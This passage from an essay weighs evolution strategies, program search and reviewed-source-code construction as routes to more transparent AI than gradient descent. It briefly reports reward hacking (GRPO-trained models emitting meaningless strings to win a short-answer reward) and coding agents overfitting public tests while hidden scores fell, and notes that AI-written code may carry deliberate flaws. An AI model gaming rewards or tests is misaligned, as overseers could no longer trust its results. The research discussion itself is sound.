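The GRPO scores differ between the studies much more than the ES scores do, so the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found may be partly due to how they ran GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the same amount of computation. GRPO improved a model's first answer more on average, while ES did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed to be right only once. ES therefore seems able to compete with reinforcement learning at this late stage of training.

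By then, however, gradient descent had already done most of the training. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) showed how much easier it is to find good solutions after the main training. In one test, Gan and Isola made 5,000 randomly altered copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the best ones, and combined their answers by vote. This method is little more than guessing, but it was competitive with both GRPO and ES. Near an untrained network, good solutions are so rare that finding them takes a method such as gradient descent. Gan and Isola think that large trained models have many specialists close by in the space of possible weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, dispute this explanation because they got similar gains by leaving the weights unchanged and adding random amounts to the model's output scores, though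 they also started from trained models.

A capable starting model also makes it less likely that every answer will be wrong, which would leave ES with nothing to learn from. Suppose the population has two copies, the test is one question, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of answering it correctly. Their scores will be equal about 98% of the time, and when they are, a version of ES that learns from the difference between scores will learn nothing. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) found that two copies could be enough for models that were already capable, if the algorithm did not rescale the scores in each round.

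Training from scratch is a more relevant test for a new foundation. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports using ES to train a six-layer language model to predict text one character at a time. The model used only 8-bit integers, which backpropagation handles poorly, and the population was as large as 1,048,576. The best version needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by a plain form of gradient descent (fewer bits mean better predictions), but it used about 180 times as many GPU hours. Because the two networks had different designs, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that a language model can learn from scratch without gradients, though doing so with that population size takes a very large amount of computing.

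### Why evolution strategies do not make networks readable

Evolution strategies (ES) produce the same kind of opaque network as gradient descent, because they too reward only performance. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems and with small enough noise, the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows.

Evolution strategies (ES) may make changes that are harder to inspect than those made by gradient descent. Abdi and colleagues found that GRPO, a gradient-based method, left about 95% of one model's weights almost unchanged, while ES altered almost all of them and moved the model about a thousand times further from its starting point. The ES model also lost about a tenth of its accuracy on an older test of common sense. Ba and colleagues attribute such forgetting to training too long on too few examples, and report that a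 small share of the larger changes accounts for the gains. An auditor would still have to identify that share.

When Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for short answers, those trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of meaningless symbols, unless they were also penalised for drifting too far from the original model. Models trained with ES did not do this in their tests. This is encouraging for alignment, but it concerns the models' behaviour and doesn't make their workings easier to follow.

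ES might be more useful for transparency as a way to train systems that backpropagation cannot handle. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used ES to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knew the answer. The model processed the two independently, so ordinary backpropagation could not train on that relation. Sarkar and colleagues suggest training networks together with symbolic modules for memory or calculation. People could then read those modules, but only because a designer had made them readable.

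### AXIOM and readable building blocks

*AXIOM* (2025), from the AI company VERSES, describes a system that learns simple video games by modelling the objects on the screen, without gradients or neural networks. The system groups pixels into objects with a position, colour and size, then sorts the objects into types. It describes their movement with a shared set of simple rules, such as those for falling, sliding or bouncing. It learns which rule applies, and when the player gains or loses points, from facts such as the nearest object and the player's last action. It adds a new component when the existing ones explain an observation badly, and every 500 frames it looks for components to merge.

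VERSES tested AXIOM on ten games of its own, with 10,000 steps of play in each, against two strong deep learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, tied for the highest in two, and had the lowest in the other two. In the game Hunt, it scored 206, while the others scored 4 and 6. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters and took 18 milliseconds to update its model after each step, while DreamerV3 had 420 million parameters and took 221 milliseconds.

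People can inspect what AXIOM has learned and correct it directly, as a transparent foundation should allow. In a game where the player loses points for missing a ball, researchers could plot the region at the bottom of the screen that the model associated with punishment. When they changed the colours of the objects halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved. But the researchers knew which part of the model used colour, so they could make it identify objects by shape alone, and its performance recovered.

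Neither AXIOM nor ES uses gradients, but only AXIOM is readable, because it builds its models from objects, types and movements, while ES builds them from ordinary network weights. Transparency therefore seems to depend more on the building blocks than on whether training uses gradients. Gradient descent may also produce readable models, since developers can use it to train networks with far fewer connections, though these networks perform less well.

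AXIOM's weakness is its narrow range. The games use plain, single-coloured shapes and follow rules that suit a model made of objects. *AXIOM* acknowledges that its makers engineered these basic assumptions and that a system for more complex worlds should discover them from data. BBF and DreamerV3, which assume much less, improved with more practice on the games where they had barely beaten random play. This resembles the pattern Sutton describes, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and general methods catch up, although nobody has shown that they would overtake AXIOM in every game.

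### Who would pay the alignment cost

The alignment tax is the extra computing or time that a safer method needs, or the capability it loses, compared with the best unsafe method. If a safer method needs k times as much computing as ordinary gradient descent to reach the same performance, k is a simple measure of the tax. Sometimes k does not exist because the safer method cannot reach that performance at all. AXIOM took less computing to update than its rivals on simple games, so its alignment tax there may be zero or negative, but no amount of computing would enable it to write an essay.

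Nobody can measure k for a transparent foundation as general as gradient descent, since none exists yet. The factor of 180 from the small ES experiment belongs to a method that isn't transparent, but it illustrates what a large k would mean. At that factor, a company with $100 million to spend on training would get a model that a rival using gradient descent could match for about $560,000. Its customers would notice the difference immediately. The main benefit of transparency, a lower risk of disaster, would go to everyone, including the rival's customers, so the company could not charge for most of it.

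A modest slowdown is easier to accept under competition. A company that can read its system may find faults sooner, and some customers, such as hospitals or air traffic controllers, may pay more for a system they can check. People who use interval arithmetic already accept slower computation in return for a guarantee. A developer with a long lead over its rivals could also use part of that lead to work on safety. These buyers and developers might support a foundation that was two or three times slower, but probably not one that was 180 times slower, except for small tasks where computing costs hardly matter.

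A rule that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, because all of them would need the same multiple of computing power. Society would still have weaker systems or wait longer for equally good ones. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a factor of 2 would delay a given level of capability by two years, and a factor of 180 by about fifteen. Governments would have to keep the rule in force for the whole delay in every country able to train such systems, and agree on a test for whether a system is transparent.

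A much slower replacement would also make the rule harder to enforce. If the permitted method were twice as slow as gradient descent, a violator using gradient descent could match the largest lawful project with half its computing power, and inspectors could reasonably hope to find that many chips. If it were 180 times slower, the violator would need less than 1% as much computing power, which would be far easier to hide. Efficiency therefore matters even to people who would accept slower progress for safety.

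## Searching for readable programs

Evolution strategies change the search method but still search through networks. Program induction instead searches for a computer program that reproduces the data. If it succeeds, a person can read the program, check its rules and correct a wrong line. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs, and most research in this field tries to reduce how many a computer has to test.

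### Fitting a program to examples

The designer first chooses a language, which determines the basic operations (primitives) that a program can combine. A person or an algorithm then proposes programs in that language. The computer runs each one on the data, discards those that give wrong answers, and keeps the short ones from the rest.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which abc should become cba and cab should become bac. A program that reverses the string fits both cases. So do a program that swaps the first and last letters and a list that stores the two answers. Given abcd, reversing produces dcba, swapping produces dbca, and the list has no answer. A preference for short programs will eliminate the list once there are more than a few examples, because the list grows with every example and the rules do not. To choose between reversing and swapping,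 we would need an example with a longer string.

### The length prior and Levin search

Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for short programs into a formula in the early 1960s. Before seeing any data, we give each program a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. We then discard every program that doesn't reproduce the data. If a 30-bit program and a 40-bit program both reproduce the data, the shorter one is 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. To make a prediction, we average the predictions of all the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

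This length prior is completely general in theory. A general-purpose language can express any pattern that a computer could generate, so every such pattern starts with some weight, and enough data in its favor will make it outweigh the others. The choice of language has a limited effect. A program written for one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. AIXI, the ideal agent that Dewey thought had never been applicable to a real system, uses this prior over all possible programs.

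In practice, nobody can calculate the weights of the surviving programs. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify in advance all the ones that never stop running. For the same reason, no general method can find the shortest program that fits a given set of data.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a way to search through programs even though some never stop. In phase k of the search, every program of length ℓ up to k runs for up to 2^(k−ℓ) steps. Short programs get the most time, no program can hold up the others, and each program's time limit doubles with each phase. The search ends when a program produces an answer that passes a test.

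Suppose that some program of ℓ bits can find the answer and test it in t steps. It will succeed in the first phase that gives it at least t steps, so for that phase 2^k is less than 2 × 2^ℓ × t. With a suitable way of encoding programs, the weights 2^(−ℓ) add up to no more than 1, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total, and all the phases up to and including it take fewer than 2 × 2^k. Putting these together gives Levin's time bound:

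total time < 4 × 2^ℓ × t

Levin search works for any problem whose answers a computer can check, and its user doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. If one program solves every problem of some type, Levin search is slower than that program only by a fixed factor, however large the problems become. But that factor is enormous. For a 100-bit program, which is about as long as twelve characters of ordinary text, it is about 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that ran a trillion steps a second would need 40 billion years to run that many steps. Levin search also can't use a program that almost works to help find one that does.

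### What a library of parts saves

Researchers usually make the problem smaller by choosing a language suited to the task. Suppose the language has 20 primitives and the right program is a sequence of 10 steps, each one a primitive. There are 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences of that length. A computer that tests a million a second would need about 118 days to try them all.

Now suppose we add five primitives that each package a useful combination of the old ones, so that the right program needs only 4 steps. There are 25^4 = 390,625 possible 4-step sequences, and the same computer tests them all in under half a second. Under the length prior, the program shrinks from about 43 bits to about 19.

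The five additions also slow the search for any program that can't use them. Such a program still needs 10 steps, and there are now 25^10 sequences of that length, so the search takes about three years instead of four months. A library is therefore useful only if its parts suit the tasks, and the natural way to find such parts is to look at solutions to earlier tasks.

In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented Bayesian program learning, a method that represented a handwritten character as a small program that draws it stroke by stroke. Reusing parts learned from other alphabets helped the method recognise further examples of an unfamiliar character, after seeing only one, about as well as people could. However, the researchers had decided in advance that the programs would consist of strokes and the relations between them.

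DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learned its library with less help. It solved the tasks it could, looked for fragments that recurred in the solutions, and turned a fragment into a new primitive when doing so reduced the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, if many solutions contain the same steps for finding the largest number in a list, a system of this kind can make those steps a single primitive, which makes a sorting program much easier to find. DreamCoder also trained a neural network to predict which primitives a new task would need, so that it could try likely programs first. The network was opaque, but it only guided the search and was not part of the resulting program. The new primitives had no names, so a reader had to work out what each one did from its definition.

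### Language models as proposers

Large language models now propose the programs. They are trained on a great deal of human code, so they mostly produce programs that a person might write. If a model produces the right program once in 10,000 attempts, the search needs about 10,000 attempts, regardless of how many other programs of that length exist.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) credits Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) with establishing this approach. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a first version of the code, and an evaluator that scores new versions. A language model receives earlier programs from a database and proposes changes to them. The system compiles and scores the results, then adds the best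 correct programs to the database for the next round. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, but gradient descent can still be part of the search. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find short programs that imitate players in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The language model wrote the structure of each program, and gradient descent fitted up to ten numbers inside it. This division of labour is sensible because gradient descent suits numbers that vary smoothly, not the structure of a program.

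One cannot tell from a high score what such a search has found. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems that followed AlphaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. When the researchers rescored some of the competitive programming solutions on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

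Nobody could sort the steps of gradient descent into kinds of edit like this. The researchers could study the whole search because the candidate programs were readable, but readability did not prevent overfitting, and they had to check for it themselves.

### Many small programs in place of one

AlphaEvolve needs a person to write the evaluator. A more ambitious use of program induction is to learn a world-model, a program that predicts what will happen next and can be scored against the data. WorldCoder, an earlier system, asked a language model for a single Python program that described a whole environment. It worked in simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) explains that in more complicated worlds, a single long program is hard to find and hard to correct piece by piece.

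PoE-World has a language model write hundreds of small programs instead, each about one regularity in a video game. One might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform gives the player a certain speed. Each program assigns a probability to every possible next value of an attribute such as an object's speed. For each value, the system raises each program's probability to the power of that program's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all the values.

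For example, suppose a program with a weight of 1 always gives 90% probability to a ball going straight and 10% to it bouncing. A second program, with a weight of 2, gives 90% to "bounce" whenever a ball touches a paddle. On contact, "straight" scores 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and "bounce" scores 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, so the combined model predicts a bounce with 90% probability. Away from the paddle, the second program gives both outcomes the same probability, so the model predicts straight movement with 90% probability. A gradient-based method finds the weights that make the observed play most likely, and the system deletes programs whose weights end up very low.

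Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with more objects in new arrangements. For each original game, the system was given a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and practised for at most 3,000 steps. A planner used the finished world-model to choose moves. The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a network by gradient descent. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's at the end of a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score above zero means the player picked up a key.

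| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much more than its rivals from a little practice, but it lost at Pong by about 12 points, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. Its result on Montezuma's Revenge is more striking because PPO never got the key. But in a separate test, PoE-World's planner reached the key in only 5 of 9 attempts, and its model predicted the whole next scene correctly for 31% of random frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

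The system learned from a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, not from the screen image. A separate tool supplied the list, and the researchers had to repair that tool by hand for each game, so they did not test the full set of Atari games. They also left exploration and the learning of rewards to others. In their conference slides, they warned that symbolic world-models "can only get us so far", because "not everything is nice objects".

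### Learning from one life

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tried a similar approach in a world with more rules and more randomness. Its system, OneLife, explores a survival game for a single episode without rewards or goals. It uses language models to decide what to explore and then to write a small law for each change it observed. Each law has a condition for when it applies and an effect on a small part of the world, such as the player's health. Gradient descent fits the weights of the laws, and each observation affects only the weights of laws that made a prediction about it.

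To test what OneLife had learned, the researchers had it rank 7 to 11 candidates for the game's next state by probability. One candidate was the true next state, and the others were impossible, such as a state in which a player had made a tool without the materials. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the researchers fitted the weights with PoE-World's method and 8.5% for a random model. On a measure that also gives partial credit when the true state ranks lower, OneLife beat the PoE-World baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios.

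The baseline used OneLife's own explorer and laws, so the comparison is a fair test of the method for fitting weights, but not of the complete PoE-World system. Leaving the weights unfitted gave 13.0%, better than the baseline, so the baseline was fairly easy to beat. Even OneLife ranked an impossible state first more than 80% of the time.

A model can be useful for planning without being accurate in every detail. In the 2025 version, Khan and colleagues wrote pairs of plans for three situations, and OneLife's model picked the better plan each time. In one of them, a weak player could fight two zombies at once or make a sword first. In the real game, the sword doubled the damage per second from 1.0 to 2.0. The model predicted 1.67 and 2.03, so it chose correctly but greatly underestimated the sword's advantage.

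Khan and colleagues concede that generating an exact future state is still difficult. OneLife also received more help with its inputs than PoE-World did, because the researchers rebuilt the game to output its complete state as structured text. They acknowledge that such a description is easy to get only in simple environments.

### From coloured grids to programs

Two systems from 2026 had to find the objects for themselves. Both played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes. A player who uses twice as many actions on a level as a first-time human gets a quarter of the credit for it.

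*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, to write programs that divided the grid into objects, predicted their behaviour and described the goal. The system also counted how often each action had produced each effect on each type of object, and used the counts to choose experiments. It scored 78.4% and completed 20 of the 25 public games. Without the counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. When it failed, it was often because it had never tried the one interaction it needed.

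Courtis and colleagues also varied how the model organised its code on one of the harder games. The version that had to keep separate rules for each type of object predicted worst, because many effects involved several objects and did not belong neatly to any one of them. Programs can therefore become tangled for much the same reason as networks. The system did best when it kept notes in ordinary English beside the code, where it could record ideas that were not ready to run.

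Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, has the best result so far from this approach. It gives a language model tools to write and test a program that simulates the game. After each revision, the model can replay every past action through the program to see which predictions were wrong. It can then use the program to search for a sequence of moves that reaches a target. Schema checks each outcome as it plays those moves in the real game, and stops at the first wrong prediction.

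With Claude Fable 5 as its language model, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games and completed all of them, using 57% as many actions as the human players. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, its ordinary programming environment. A model in Claude Code can also keep notes and write programs, so the gain came from how Schema organised the work.

On the ten hardest games, with the weaker Opus 4.8, the full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of code. Keeping the program but no longer comparing its predictions with outcomes was worse than using prose, at 52.4%. In one game, the program wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable. The agent continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

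Schema's programs also kept knowledge usable for a long time. In a maze of 256 rooms, Schema learned that the player slides on ice until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-move route through a new room, and every prediction was correct.

Zeng and colleagues ran these tests themselves, using only public games because the organisers do not release the others for general academic use. They also report that the organisers scored GPT-6 Astra on non-public games at 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the model's provider, so a system can do very well on these games without Schema. Courtis and colleagues say of their own system that a program that correctly reproduces past events may still be wrong about objects the agent has never touched. They add that the system would need major extensions to handle random or continuous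 worlds.

### Which parts people can read

Program induction is most transparent when the finished product is just the program. If AlphaEvolve produces a scheduling rule for a data centre, engineers can read the rule, test it and run it without a language model. The model that proposed it stays opaque, so they have to review the code well enough to catch mistakes or deliberate flaws. Proposals to build whole AI systems from reviewed source code depend on this requirement, which is hard to meet. Longer programs also take more work to review, and PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines.

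In Schema, by contrast, the language model decides what to investigate, what to aim for and when to act, while the program describes what would happen if the agent took an action. In the earlier example of the maze with red doors, a person could read in the program that reaching a door ends the level, but not whether the agent was inclined to pursue doors or red things. Schema reveals part of the answer because the model has to write each target as a condition that the computer can test, but the model's reasons for choosing that target remain in its weights.

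A readable program can also depend on inputs from a tool that is hard to interpret. The rule "the player dies on touching a skull" is readable, but its accuracy depends on the tool that identifies which pixels are a skull. That task is manageable in an Atari game or on a grid of plain colours, but the best tools for photographs are neural networks. A reader could then follow the rule without knowing exactly what the network classifies as a skull.

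### Whether program search can replace gradient descent

The recent systems replace gradient descent in one respect. Schema learned each game without changing the language model's weights, and it recorded what it learned in code that people can inspect. PoE-World also got further than PPO with little practice. These results suggest that program search could be a good way for an existing AI system to learn about a new environment if that environment has fairly definite rules.

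Program search is much less convincing as a foundation for building such systems in the first place. Every strong result since FunSearch relies on a language model already trained by gradient descent. PoE-World and OneLife also use gradients to fit their weights. None of these systems has produced a readable program that can translate French or recognise a cat, as Soares's standard of broad applicability would require.

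Avoiding gradient descent entirely would mean finding programs without the language model. Learned libraries would help, but even with a library, DreamCoder needed a neural network to guide its search. In the worked example, blind search took up to 118 days to find a 10-step program, and each additional step would multiply that time by 20.

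## Building AI systems as reviewed source code

Program search needs a language model to propose code, and in agents such as Schema the model is also needed to choose each action. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes using language models only to write an AI system as ordinary source code. Other programs and people would review every change, and developers would deploy the audited code without the models that wrote it. Segerie and Gédéon, who work at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA in France, describe their case as armchair reasoning and the plan as speculative.

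### The loop

Constructability is also called "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. It shows which lines the author wants to add or remove, and the code stays as it is until a reviewer accepts the change.

Development starts with a simple program that does its task badly. Developers run it, find a failure and ask a language model for a fix. Other language models review the change, automatic tests check the affected modules, and the new version may run in a simulation before a person approves it. Then the developers look for the next failure. In one proposed way to build a Go player, an existing engine would flag the moves that lost a game, one language model would explain the better move, and another would turn the explanation into code.

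Unlike a step of gradient descent, a pull request changes only a few lines, for a stated reason, and version-control software records it. If a household robot starts to break plates, its developers can look up which change caused the problem. They may also notice when the program has the wrong goal. For example, in a game where the player should reach a coin, a reviewer can distinguish code that locates the coin from code that always moves right, even if both have passed every test so far.

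The finished system would not learn after deployment. Any new ability would have to go through the loop again.

### Small networks and narrow services

Segerie and Gédéon would like to use only plain code, but they expect to need some neural networks for now. In their hybrid stage, shallow networks handle small tasks that are hard to write as code, such as turning pixels into simple parts. Each network would be trained only on data so narrow that it probably couldn't learn anything more complex. For example, one might detect wheels and another windows, and readable code would determine whether the parts make up a car.

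They also prefer many specialised systems to a single general one, an idea they take from Eric Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services. A robot housekeeper, for example, would have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They think a fully autonomous general AI would be too dangerous even if its code were readable, because it might replace people.

Constructability already works for modest tasks. One reader of the post pointed out that programmers are doing the same thing when they ask a language model for a text-matching rule to replace a trained classifier. The post's possible targets range from a program that screens job applications without using protected characteristics to a plain-code version of a large language model.

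### What happened to Stockfish

Segerie and Gédéon's main evidence that plain code can go further is Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers. Stockfish searches ahead through possible moves and uses an evaluation to score the positions it reaches. Until 2020, the evaluation was a formula made of chess concepts that experts had written by hand, and contributors tested proposed changes by having the engine play itself thousands of times. By Segerie and Gédéon's count, the program stayed at about 14,000 lines from version 1.0 to version 10, while its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo. A player rated 780 Elo above an opponent should take about 99% of the points. People therefore improved a readable program to a superhuman level through small, tested changes.

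But on 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network evaluation. In tests published in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 fast games against the hand-written version, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, an advantage of about 93 Elo. The advantage was about 89 Elo in slower games on more processor threads. The developers kept both evaluations at first. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), a change that same day used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, because the old formula was faster. The first official release with a network gained about 130 Elo, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

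The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation three years later, on 11 July 2023 according to Marek Soszynski, who started a forum thread about it. The formula made up roughly a quarter of the code but by then added only about 2 Elo. Some had hoped that its concepts might give the network useful inputs, but this "did not materialize", according to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*. The project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network, enough for the network to take about 81% of the points in games between them. The developers trained the network in Stockfish 19, a recent version, on hundreds of billions of positions.

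The figure of 250 Elo overstates the weakness of plain code, because the developers froze the formula in 2020 and kept improving the network. The 2020 tests are a fairer comparison. In those tests, a new network beat the formula, which contributors had tuned for years, by about 90 Elo. The old formula is still good. In an informal test, a contributor to *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* ran Stockfish 16 without its network and reported that it ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines at fast chess.

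Stockfish is therefore evidence that readable code can be superhuman at a narrow task, but not that it can keep up with neural networks. Segerie and Gédéon want developers to start with hybrid systems and replace the networks with code over time. Stockfish's developers moved in the opposite direction, from code to a hybrid, although they were under no commercial pressure. Its search is still ordinary code, but a network now evaluates positions.

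### Eureka's rewards and Voyager's skills

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates and the system trained a robot with each. The system then picked the best candidate and gave GPT-4 a summary of how each term in that formula had changed during training. After five rounds, it kept the best reward function overall. In one task, where a robot hand had to turn an object, GPT-4 began with a term for the object's rotation and a term for the distance of the fingertips. It later weighted these 0.5 and 0.3, and subtracted 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. The reward functions matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks.

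A programmer can read such a formula in a minute, but it describes only what the training should encourage. The movements came from a neural network that the researchers trained with PPO, so someone who read the formula still wouldn't know what the agent was pursuing, as in the maze with red doors. Segerie and Gédéon call Eureka very similar to their plan, except that they would write all the agent's code, which is most of the difficulty.

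*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) came closer by having GPT-4 write the actions themselves for an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4 picks a task suited to the agent's situation, receives the five most relevant functions from a library, and writes a new function for the task. The agent runs the function, and GPT-4 has up to four rounds to correct it using error messages, reports from the game and criticism from a second copy of GPT-4. If the second copy confirms success, Voyager adds the function to the library under a name such as "craftStoneShovel".

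Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as comparable agents. It made a diamond tool in one run out of three, and in none without its library of functions. Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts at four new tasks without the library and succeeded in 4 of 12 with it. This suggests that skills written as code can hold knowledge that other systems can use.

Segerie and Gédéon would stop such a library from growing, review it, delete skills such as fighting humans, and only then release the agent. However, GPT-4 chose Voyager's goals and decided how to combine its skills, so without GPT-4 somebody would have to write code for those decisions too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they were not trying to solve 3D perception or motor control. A software interface gave Voyager information about nearby blocks and creatures and turned commands like "mine this block"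 into movements.

### An experiment with daisies

Segerie and Gédéon tested perception with a small prototype that recognises one class of pictures, mostly daisies, from the ImageNet photograph collection. They defined the flower as a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and the flower head as petals and a disk. A segmentation tool cut the photographs into pieces. Language models proved too unreliable to sort the pieces, so Segerie and Gédéon sorted them by hand. They then trained a small network to recognise each part, and connected the parts with networks of only 25 parameters.

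The flower-head detector was 85% accurate, and the leaf and stem detectors were about 90% accurate. The full model reached 76% accuracy on a balanced set of pictures, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with three convolutional layers and 1,000 parameters reached 92%, so the readable design made three times as many errors.

An earlier version of the post seems to have had different numbers. One reader quoted a score of 79% and a limit of 1,000 neurons for each small network, and asked whether the ordinary network had only 1,000 parameters, since that would make it much smaller. The current text gives 76% and states both sizes in parameters. The comparison still isn't equal, because the limit applies to each small network separately. The leaf and stem detectors have 960 parameters each, or 1,920 together, so the divided system did worse than the ordinary network despite having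 more parameters.

The division did have some of the expected benefits. In one picture, the authors could see that the petal detector was working and the disk detector was not, so they knew which part to repair. They also replaced the petal detector with one from a different training run, and accuracy hardly changed.

But this does not prove that each part performs the task it is labeled with. In a discussion of the pair's Manifund funding request, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon wrote that even a one-layer network can adapt to a component that has learned the wrong task, as had happened in the prototype before they corrected it. A "petal detector" might respond to white patches instead of petals, and the layer above it could learn to compensate. Developers would therefore have to test each part separately as well as the whole system.

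All the detectors were still trained networks, so the experiment tested only the hybrid stage, not plain code. The funding request proposed extending the experiment to five randomly chosen classes and turning most of the networks into code, but the page lists the project as not funded. One commenter who offered money said failure was the most likely outcome and doubted that fully plain-coded systems would ever be practical for the kinds of AI that cause most concern. The commenter saw more promise in splitting one large model into several smaller ones.

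### Ten million concepts

A connectionist system consists of many simple units, and its knowledge is spread across the connections between them. Segerie and Gédéon's plan depends on whether general, human-like performance requires such a system or whether something more modular could achieve it, a question they call "non-connectionism scalability". They suggest testing whether a plain-code or hybrid program could beat AlphaZero, the self-taught game-playing system, at Go, and whether one could beat GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

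They support their optimism with a rough count. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. If each took 10 lines of code, the total would be 100 million lines, which they give as the size of Apple's macOS. They also cite a forecast that copies of a model from 2030 could do 1.8 million years of human work, and estimate that Google's code took about 600,000 years. They see no conflict with the Bitter Lesson, since their loop would also use a lot of computing power.

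The weak assumption is that each concept takes only ten lines of code. A child can learn the word "daisy" in less than a minute, but only because she can already see a white shape in the grass as a flower. The estimate leaves out that ability, which nobody knows how to write in ten lines. It also treats concepts as separate. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, and if only one pair in a million needed its own rule, that would add 50 million rules.

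Segerie and Gédéon point out that researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so at least some of a network's knowledge comes in pieces that people can learn. They accept that someone would still have to code these concepts. But a program needs the complete rule, whereas a grandmaster can fill in what a lesson leaves out.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

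Writing 100 million lines of code seemed a huge task in April 2024, a month after an early automated software engineer called Devin appeared, but it now looks feasible. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Claude translated 535,496 lines, and the new version passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform 11 days after the work began.

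As many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The copies then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and the failing tests. Sumner says the work cost about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in a good result, but outsiders can download the new version and test it.

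At that price, about 31 cents per original line, 100 million lines would cost about $31 million. Many companies spend more than this on a large software project, so the cost of typing out the code is no longer a good objection to constructability.

However, the Bun project was a translation, so the Zig version already specified what every Rust function had to do, and the tests made more than a million checks that did not depend on the language. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks such a project needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. He quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds the same Claude model best at hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions.

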